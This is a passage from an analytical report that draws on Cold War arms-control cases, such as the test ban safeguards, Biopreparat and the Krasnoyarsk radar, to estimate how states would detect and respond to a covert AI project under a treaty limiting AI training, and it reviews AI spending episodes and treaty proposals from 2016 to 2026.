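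- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy gave senators written assurances on these points in September, and on the 24th the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a state that followed the rules would still have lost some time, though less than the United States lost in 1961 and 1962.

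The safeguards were meant to prevent a repeat of that delay. Better detection would reduce the head start a cheater could gain before anyone noticed. Underground tests would keep American weapons improving in the meantime. Keeping ships, aircraft and islands ready would reduce the number of months between a decision to test in the atmosphere and the first explosion.

Eighteen months earlier, in his March 1962 address, Kennedy had told the country that such readiness was impossible. He said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby in case another country broke its word. The new treaty partly solved this problem by leaving underground testing legal. Scientists could go on designing and testing bombs, and only the atmospheric part of the programme had to stand idle.

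### What the safeguards cost and how long they lasted

The government acted on all four. It launched the first pair of Vela satellites, which could detect nuclear explosions in space, a week after the treaty came into force in October 1963. It enlarged Johnston Island, a Pacific base about 800 miles from Hawaii, and kept it available for atmospheric tests. The three weapons laboratories each received a converted jet aircraft fitted with instruments. Their crews practised on simulated tests, and from 1965 the scientists on board also used the aircraft for research on solar eclipses.

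The safeguards had no single budget, and their cost is hard to separate from money the United States would have spent on nuclear weapons anyway. Detection was relatively cheap. Project Vela's $60 million in one year was little more than 0.1 per cent of American defence spending at the time. The underground tests cost far more and also had political drawbacks. The United States conducted about 700 of them between the treaty and 1992, roughly twice as many tests as in all the years before the treaty. People had hoped the treaty would slow the arms race, but it came with a promise to continue much of it underground.

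The safeguards that gave people regular work lasted best. The laboratories stayed open, and underground tests continued for almost thirty years. Readiness for atmospheric tests seems to have declined during the 1970s, as the chance of using it came to seem unlikely, and Congress ended the funding for Johnston Island's standby role in 1993. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing, so nobody found out whether the arrangements would have shortened the delay. Nobody can show that they deterred Soviet atmospheric tests either, since Moscow could test underground and had its own reasons to keep the treaty.

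Koch and colleagues urge the United States to identify likely violations, and its own responses to them, before it ratifies an agreement, but they admit that a government may be reluctant to reveal that it is preparing for its partner to cheat. The Chiefs overcame this reluctance in 1963 because the treaty needed the Senate's approval and senators wanted the Chiefs' support. If leaders concluded an agreement without a legislature, sceptics would have less opportunity to insist on safeguards.

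Readiness also declines when the activity stops. In 1961, after a pause of nearly three years, the United States needed two weeks to resume nuclear testing. It ended underground testing in 1992, and the following year its government set a goal of being able to test again within two to three years. The difference is partly due to stricter safety rules and more elaborate experiments, but experienced people had also retired or moved to other work. A state that halted AI training could lose its researchers in the same way, even if it kept its compute in working order.

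## 1963–1992: build-ups and violations that produced no surge

Between 1963 and 1992 the United States discovered a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, an illegal radar in Siberia and a missile build-up much bigger than the one it had feared in 1960. No quick surge followed any of these discoveries. The reaction to Sputnik is famous partly because it was so large, and a cheater that knew only such dramatic cases would overestimate the danger of exposure.

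### The build-up that officials expected to stop

In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, McNamara said there was no indication that it wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs, over 40 per cent more than the United States. No treaty had forbidden the build-up, and American satellites had photographed the silos under construction.

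The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used this episode to attack the belief, encouraged by the missile gap, that American officials always exaggerate Soviet forces. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he checked 51 predictions that secretaries of defense made in their annual budget statements between 1962 and 1971. Each prediction gave a range. In February 1962, for example, the secretary expected 350 to 650 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1967, and the actual number was about 570. The midpoint of the range was too high in only two cases, and even the top was too low in 42.

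| | ICBMs | Submarine-launched missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Midpoint above the actual number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Average predicted increase, as a share of the actual increase | 33% | 47% | – | – |

The last row is the most damaging, because much of each force already existed when the secretary made his prediction. Analysts' estimates of silos under construction were on average only 3 per cent too low. But they underestimated how many more silos the Soviet Union would begin, because they kept expecting it to slow down. Wohlstetter thought that many Americans believed a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and that they assumed Soviet leaders agreed. Embarrassment at having overestimated Soviet missiles during the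 missile gap also encouraged underestimates.

Meanwhile the United States was spending less on strategic forces. In a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, Wohlstetter calculated that the budget for these forces had fallen from over $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974, both in 1974 prices. From 1961 the decline averaged about 8 per cent a year. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons had fallen by about 60 per cent from its peak.

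The figures rule out a surge in strategic spending while the Soviet Union was catching up. The decline does not prove that Washington was indifferent to the build-up, because the Air Force had retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers, missiles in silos were cheaper to run, and the war in Vietnam was also taking money.

### The replies to Wohlstetter

Several critics argued that Wohlstetter had counted the wrong things. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68, mostly agreed with him but added a case of overestimation in a comment printed with Wohlstetter's second article. He recalled that American officials had once expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range interceptors against ballistic missiles. It deployed fewer than 100. The Americans put several independently aimed warheads on each of their newer missiles, partly to get through the defences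 they expected. Soviet planners then gave up on short-range interceptors, which would have been useless against so many warheads.

In the same issue, Jeremy Stone and Schelling's co-author Morton Halperin objected more broadly that officials had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles but overestimated how soon those missiles would become accurate and carry several warheads. The overestimates had helped to justify new American programmes. They also pointed out that officials can make a small threat look large by releasing secret information selectively, whatever the classified estimate is.

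The best-known reply came from Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), a history by his grandson, Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures. He compared the two powers to "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other's weapons for a lead that had no military or political use. The United States had answered Soviet missile defences with its own defences and multiple warheads, and Moscow had then begun to do the same. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but noted that each government studied the other's weapons almost desperately.

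The United States did react, as the critics said. By the mid-1970s its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), although it had no more launchers than in 1967. But it added these warheads while its strategic budget was shrinking, and mainly in response to expected Soviet defences rather than the growing number of Soviet missiles. A state can respond to a rival's build-up by improving the weapons it already has, and counting missiles or dollars misses much of that response.

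The response may also have been late rather than absent. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile with independently aimed warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. American analysts now raised their projections, some to as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force. Total American defence spending rose from $134 billion in fiscal 1980 to $273 billion in fiscal 1986, an increase of roughly half after inflation. If the missile build-up helped cause that surge, the response took well over ten years. As in 1938 and 1950, the large sums came after an invasion, this time of Afghanistan by the Soviet Union in December 1979.

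### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention did not provide for inspections, but a party that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union enlarged its own programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

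In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, and its suspicions became public almost at once. But farm animals in the region did catch anthrax, and several respected American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. One of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, took a team to the city in 1992. In 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the accident.

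Officials in Washington were convinced long before that. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, and some of its political opponents agreed. Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) contains an article by the Republican senator Malcolm Wallop, which Reagan's national security adviser recommended to him. Wallop complained that Senator Joseph Biden accepted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention but still supported SALT II, an unratified treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Like Biden, many people in Washington thought the violation was real but no reason to give up agreements about weapons that worried them more.

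### The defector and the private protest

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than Western analysts had imagined, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. His account made the British and American governments much more certain, but they did not make it public. In May 1990 their ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, and within weeks Margaret Thatcher and George Bush each raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

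The two governments were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification, conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons. They wanted him to stay in power, and a public accusation would have helped his opponents in Moscow and the US senators who opposed the treaties. The Soviet military would also have learned from it how much Pasechnik had revealed. The two governments may also have hoped that Gorbachev could close a programme more easily if he did not first have to deny publicly that it existed.

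Private pressure worked slowly and only in part. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but the staff had cleaned them beforehand and refused to answer many questions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted to Bush in early 1992 that the programme existed, and he banned it in April. In May he publicly blamed the military for the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Russia agreed to further visits that September, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

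Neither government rebuilt an offensive programme. Nixon's officials had decided in 1969 that biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that American work would encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Soviet programme changed neither argument, and producing anthrax weapons could not have protected Americans from a Soviet anthrax attack. The United States instead spent several times as much as before on vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, though from a low base.

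American policy on chemical weapons was different. The United States resumed production in 1987, after a pause of 18 years. The Soviet Union had a large stock, no treaty yet banned possession, and American commanders saw a battlefield use for the weapons. The Reagan administration was therefore willing to match a Soviet weapon when it could do so legally and expected some benefit.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

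The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited missile defences. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors over its own territory. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of miles of Soviet land. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking satellites.

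The radar's location showed that it violated the treaty, but its purpose was harder to prove. Wallop had warned in his article that summer that the Soviet Union had five radars capable of managing a national missile defence, but that absolute proof of their purpose would probably never come without a battle. The Krasnoyarsk radar's low frequency made it poorly suited to guiding interceptors. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site because building in the Arctic, where the treaty would have allowed a radar, was much more expensive. If so, the violation gave Moscow a cheaper warning system and almost no head start in missile defence.

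The United States complained privately at first and publicly from January 1984. It did not leave the treaty or build an inland radar of its own. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer observe the SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations in general. His government later said that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. Gorbachev stopped construction in October 1987. Two years later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was an open violation, and demolition followed. American pressure succeeded after six years because the United States could withhold a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted.

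American spending on missile defence rose steeply, from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to about $3.6 billion in fiscal 1988, but the radar did not prompt the programme. Reagan had announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down missiles, on 23 March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar. His reasons included a dislike of relying on retaliation and a belief that Soviet research on missile defence was well advanced. The radar gave supporters of the programme a good argument in Congress and may have won them some money, but nobody can say how much. Every year, Congress still gave Reagan less than he asked for.

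### Why a government may keep quiet

Wallop took up Iklé's doubts about democracies and added several political reasons for staying silent about violations. Politicians who have staked their reputations on an agreement do not want voters to see it fail. A leader who announces a violation must also propose an expensive new policy to deal with it. While talks continue, no time seems right to accuse the other side, and each ally can use another's hesitation to justify its own. Wallop opposed arms control and thought all this showed weakness.

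A government that wants to preserve an agreement may also have a strategic reason to hide a violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model an enforcer that learns of a violation before other states do and can either expose the violator or say nothing. Exposure may force the violator to back down, but it may also lead a third state to break the rules, either because it now feels threatened or because it concludes that cheating is common and has few consequences.

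Suppose the enforcer values each state's compliance at *V* and loses a small amount *s* by concealing evidence. Suppose also that the violator will not back down, and that the third state would copy the violation if it knew about it but would otherwise comply. Publishing the evidence then leaves the enforcer with nothing, because neither state complies. Concealing it keeps the third state in the agreement and is worth *V* − *s*, so the enforcer should conceal the violation if *s* is less than *V*. If the violator would back down, or the third state would comply regardless, the enforcer does better to publish.

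Carnegie and Carson tested this on secret nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents. They found that American leaders hid programmes that they thought they could not reverse and that might lead other states to seek the bomb. The drawback, they note, is that once states know an enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them.

The model fits Krasnoyarsk fairly well, since few countries could have copied the radar, and publicizing it carried little risk. It fits the biological case less well. In the model, punishment follows only after exposure, but London and Washington pressed Moscow without exposing its program. They also feared mainly that exposure would hurt Gorbachev and the other treaties, not that third states would stop complying. An AI agreement with many members would be closer to the model, because a government that found a covert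 project it could not stop might say nothing for fear that other members would start their own.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a related choice for the violator, which can reveal a secret military capability to gain political advantage or hide it to keep it effective in war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can potentially be duplicated and if the rival may not be able to counter it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, says that a state may conceal a system to delay the rival's response, or reveal part of it to make the rival waste money on defences.

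A cheater has more reason to hide an AI project than a weapon, because the project keeps producing gains in secret, whereas a hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. Green and Long's reasoning implies that the cheater would be more likely to reveal its lead once it doubted that its rival could catch up. A voluntary announcement might therefore mean that the rival's surge would come too late, unless the cheater was bluffing, as Khrushchev did.

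### Which of these conditions would apply to AI

Sputnik was unmistakable, but the Soviet missile force grew over several years, so at each stage officials could believe that it was about to level off. In the year to October 1967 it grew from 340 launchers to 720, and the Pentagon still predicted a slowdown. A covert AI project might also come to light gradually, through chip shipments, electricity use and the movements of researchers. Analysts who had decided that the rival wanted only a small project as insurance could keep explaining away each new sign.

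The need to protect secret sources would probably also make it hard to publicize a hidden training run. The United States could describe a radar the size of a large building without revealing much about how it gathered intelligence, but Britain could not describe Biopreparat's work without revealing what Pasechnik had said. Evidence of a hidden run would probably come from a defector or an intercepted message, so the biological case is the closer comparison.

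A matching capability would be far more useful to a responding state in AI than in biological weapons, so the state would have less reason to hold back. Advanced AI systems can do research, write software and strengthen defences, and a state that restarted training would gain from them even if the rival's project turned out to be small. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it makes a surge more likely. The wish to protect other agreements could keep a responding state quiet, as it did London and Washington in 1990, or give it leverage, as Gorbachev's wish for a new treaty gave Washington over Krasnoyarsk.

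The columnist Joseph Alsop, in another comment printed with Wohlstetter's second article, proposed a different rule for uncertain evidence. He argued that in the few cases where a mistake could destroy the country, a government should insure against the danger even if most analysts think it isn't real. By his account, about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a missile gap in October 1960, and he thought Eisenhower had been wrong to bet that they were mistaken. A government that followed Alsop's rule would respond to a covert AI project much sooner than the United States responded to the Soviet missile build-up, but it would also respond to projects that did not exist, as it would have responded in 1960 to a missile gap that did not exist.

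## 2016–2026: AI advances and the spending that followed them

The investor Kai-Fu Lee compared AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go champion to Sputnik, and another investor, Marc Andreessen, said the same of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, caused similar alarm outside the United States.

In each case the developer announced its own advance rather than being exposed, and there was no agreement to violate. The companies that had to respond were already racing. These cases can therefore show whether a rival's advance makes a country speed up AI development, but not how quickly a country would restart it after a pause.

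### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, China's top player. In July 2017, sixteen months after the first match, China's State Council published a plan for the country to match the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

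Kai-Fu Lee wrote in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that more than 280 million people in China had watched the match against Lee Sedol. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on officials. These accounts are fair evidence that AlphaGo drew political attention to AI, but they offer little information about spending. The plan's best-known figures, such as an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030, were output targets, not budgets. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University later estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion.

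China was also making AI policy before the AlphaGo match. Its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015 listed AI as a priority, and four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, probably too soon for AlphaGo to have prompted it. The Obama administration published its own AI strategy that October, which gave Chinese planners another reason to write one. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of an existing policy, much as Sputnik did for American science teaching.

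China came close to the United States in AI but did not overtake it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. It is hard to say how much the 2017 plan contributed to this. DeepSeek, the company that most alarmed Americans, grew out of a hedge fund and used its money.

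### DeepSeek's R1 and the American measures

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek also reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on had cost less than $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments.

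A week later, on 27 January, investors cut nearly $600 billion from the market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI training. Shareholders feared that if good models were so cheap, American companies would need fewer chips. When a rival's advance in AI is an advance in efficiency, it is unclear at first whether to respond by spending more or less, whereas nobody concluded from Sputnik that the United States could spend less on rockets.

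By that day the US government had announced its largest AI measures of the month. On 21 January President Trump presented Stargate, a private venture that promised to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Construction at its first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024. On 23 January he ordered officials to write an AI action plan, which they published in July.

Many of the government's next steps were defensive. Several agencies and states banned DeepSeek from official devices. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, without a licence. It relented that summer, and in December Trump agreed to let China buy a more powerful chip, the H200. By late April 2026 China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips, according to Lohn, apparently because its government preferred to build up Chinese suppliers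 even if that meant shortages.

Federal funding for AI research and development has stayed at around $3.3 billion a year for four years, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. By contrast, a Senate bill for fiscal 2027 would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, including those meant to keep technology away from China (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). That is more than twice the $191 million the bureau had in fiscal 2025.

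### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a public mobilization was the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research that Trump launched in November 2025, ten months after R1. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data.

On 22 July 2026 the US government announced that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, places the mission in a tradition of "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions".

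Officials used China to justify the programme. Darío Gil, who leads it, warned of "strategic surprise" and asked how fast China was moving (Liu, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026). Republicans made the same case at a House hearing in July, while the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, accused the administration of strengthening China by damaging American research (IANS, *US pushes AI science race against China*, 2026).

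But much of the $5 billion is not new money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Genesis began without a defined budget, and that Kratsios told the House committee the money would come out of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

The sums that officials itemised are smaller than the headline. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, lists the main ones:

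| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy, first research awards | over $250 million |
| Department of Defense, fiscal 2026 | over $200 million |
| Department of Defense, fiscal 2027 | over $1.3 billion |
| NASA, over the next few years | over $100 million |
| Companies and other partners | over $800 million |

The federal items total about $1.9 billion, and the largest falls in a year for which Congress had not yet approved a budget. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the partners' $800 million separately, and that sum may include contributions in kind. Google, for example, offered $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

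Genesis also pays mainly for applying AI to problems such as cancer, the electricity grid and nuclear materials. This may help scientists discover more, but it would do little to help a country catch up with a rival that had trained a much stronger model.

### The proposed cut to the National Science Foundation

While the White House was promoting Genesis, it asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027. The $4.8 billion cut would be almost as large as all the Genesis commitments together. The NSF, which had gained more from Sputnik than any other agency in proportion to its size, would lose more than half its budget. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, told Liu that Genesis was worthwhile but could not replace the NSF, which had funded much of the research behind today's AI.

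Congress has resisted the cuts. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion and the Senate's bill has $8.83 billion, compared with $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation campaigns against the cuts, but the Senate committee's summary gives the same total for its bill.

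At the end of November 2026, the Senate had not passed any of the twelve fiscal 2027 spending bills, and a stopgap law kept agencies at largely fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The two parties were deadlocked, partly over defence spending and money for the war in Iran, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described a government shutdown as increasingly possible. Democrats, who won the midterm elections, take control of Congress in January.

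Even a full budget does not guarantee that researchers will receive the money. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in grants that the NSF was holding up, and he said he did not know the details.

### Why the response differed from Sputnik

In July 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok compared the US responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek in his Marginal Revolution post *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. He wrote that the United States expanded research, reformed education and welcomed foreign talent after Sputnik. After DeepSeek, it proposed cutting the NSF by 56 per cent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 per cent, attacked its universities and raised tariffs.

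The contrast is real, but Tabarrok compares money that Congress voted after Sputnik with cuts that a president only proposed. Congress rejected most of the NSF cut for fiscal 2026. On the evidence so far, federal science funding has stagnated rather than collapsed since DeepSeek. The administration wanted the cuts for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

Tabarrok asks why the response was so different and offers only a partial answer. He thinks some of the retreat continues an older trend of favouring defence and welfare over innovation in the federal budget. The flat AI research budget fits this, because it had levelled off before R1 became known. Congress's behaviour fits less well. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) finds that the agency's standing in the executive branch collapsed over twenty years, while the appropriations committees kept defending it. Congress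 also wanted to spend more than the president did in 1958, but it secured large increases then, whereas in 2026 it was trying to prevent a cut.

DeepSeek also gave Congress less reason to act than Sputnik had. Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead, whereas R1 matched an American model that was already on sale. American engineers could download and study R1, which they could not do with a Soviet rocket. And in 1957 the government paid for most American research, so a response had to come from public budgets, whereas in 2025 private companies were building the leading AI systems. Any of these differences could have weakened the public response, and a single episode cannot show which mattered most.

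### Private investment

If companies now do the work that governments did in 1957, their accounts should show a surge in spending. The table's figures are in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 113 | 175 | 295 |
| Private investment in American AI companies | 67 | 109 | 286 |
| Federal AI research and development | about 3.3 | about 3.3 | about 3.3 |

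The first row comes from the companies' annual results and includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The second comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Adding the two rows would count some money twice, because AI companies pass much of the money they raise to data-centre owners. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* cites the Index's finding that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

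Private spending grew faster after January 2025. Capital spending by the three companies rose by about 55 per cent in 2024 and by almost 70 per cent in 2025. If it had risen by 55 per cent again in 2025, it would have reached about $270 billion, some $25 billion less than it did. By this rough measure, which starts from an unusually low year in 2023, most of the 2025 increase would have happened without DeepSeek. Investment in AI companies accelerated far more, but much of that came from a few very large funding rounds.

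The timing of the announcements also suggests that DeepSeek was not the main cause. Microsoft announced on 3 January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its fiscal year. On 24 January, four days after R1's release and before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta said its capital spending would rise from $39 billion to between $60 billion and $65 billion. A company is unlikely to plan such an increase in four days. Alphabet raised its plan twice later in the year and cited demand from cloud customers.

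R1 could easily have reduced investment, as shareholders expected on 27 January. Executives argued that cheaper AI would be put to more uses and so require more computing. They had an interest in saying so because they had already committed the money, but the spending did continue.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what American companies released. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to bring forward some releases, and in August 2025 the company published its first downloadable language models since 2019. The White House's action plan had encouraged open models the month before. A rival's advance can change a competitor's choices even when it has little visible effect on the competitor's total spending. Companies that are already investing as fast as they can obtain chips, power and capital can't speed up much. A state whose companies had spent years under a limit might be able to increase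 investment much more, if it had kept the chips.

### Mythos and the reaction in Beijing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. China learned that the capability existed but could not test it.

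ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates early reactions from Chinese technology media, which mostly took Anthropic's claims seriously. One article imagined the company selling protection to firms that shared its values. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, quotes a commentator as saying that China was still sharpening its swords while its opponent set up machine guns. At a meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank unofficially asked Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos, and the company refused. Some American officials now thought their country's lead had grown from about six months to nine months or a year.

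Chinese officials were still anxious in August because they feared that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon (Stan, 2026, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*). Their public response was mainly diplomatic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying China might overtake the United States.

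None of these accounts describes a new Chinese spending programme in response to Mythos. Beijing may have started one in secret, or kept to its existing plans. Its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into 70 per cent of the economy by 2027, was already under way. Lohn argues that China has a different goal, which is to spread cheap and adequate models as widely as possible, so it may not have felt it had to match Mythos at once. A shortage of advanced chips would also have made a quick response difficult.

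Chinese developers would have known they were in a race even without Mythos. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates an essay by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. Liu keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same systems without him.

### Europe's loss of access

Europe reacted more strongly in June, when it lost access to Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The next day, Euronews reported talk of a "wake-up call" in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026).

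The European Union had already launched a €200 billion programme in April 2025, with €150 billion to come from companies and five very large data centres included (TechTarget's *The €200B gamble*). Europe's new measures after the cut-off were modest by comparison. The European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, and two research institutes prepared to open a Franco-German AI centre, due to begin work by the end of the year, according to ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse*.

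Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European businesses still cared more about performance than about where their AI came from. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had access by September. That access probably made a European substitute seem less urgent.

Europe also lacked the means for a surge. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5 per cent, against more than 75 per cent for the United States. She wants Europe to reach 20 per cent within five years, but warns that its attempts to build leading models will take years and might fail. In the meantime, she advises Europe to bargain for access to American models.

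### What followers learn from public models

China stayed within about half a year of the United States partly because American companies sell access to their models. A developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. This saves a follower some of the leader's work, as espionage did for the Soviet bomb designers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless.

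Founder Park, a Chinese outlet that ChinaTalk translates, argued after the Mythos announcement that this shortcut would close. If the best models are no longer on public sale, competitors cannot distil them and will find it harder to learn how they work. A covert project would withhold its models from the beginning, so the responding state would have to rediscover the cheater's methods or steal them. How quickly DeepSeek matched o1 would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly that state could catch up.

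## 2025–2026: estimates of a covert AI project's lead and of a rival's surge

In the AI episodes since 2016, the side that had to respond was already racing. If the United States and China had instead agreed to hold back, the cheater's lead and its rival's recovery would both depend on what the agreement let each side keep. Nobody can observe that situation, so the estimates come from people who design treaties and people who calculate how quickly a national AI programme could grow.

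As of December 2026, there is no sign of an agreement in force between the two countries to limit AI training. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, written almost two years after DeepSeek's R1, still describes an American slowdown as a matter of debate, and notes that the White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". According to Semafor's *View*, China's top diplomat said in June that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. Such an organisation would not by itself limit anyone's training. Several groups have published proposals for an agreement, and two are detailed enough to base estimates on.

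### A halt and a slow climb

The first is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It would stop dangerous AI development until somebody can show that superintelligence is safe to build. Owners of chip clusters larger than about 16 H100s would have to put them in declared, monitored facilities. MIRI's researchers admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, but they think racing would be worse.

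The second is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems would have taken over AI research completely. The two countries pause new training but keep using existing models. They also trace the world's AI chips and move them into licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other.

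According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology will need another one or two years of development. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together. They would hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s until about 2040, while researchers and AI systems worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

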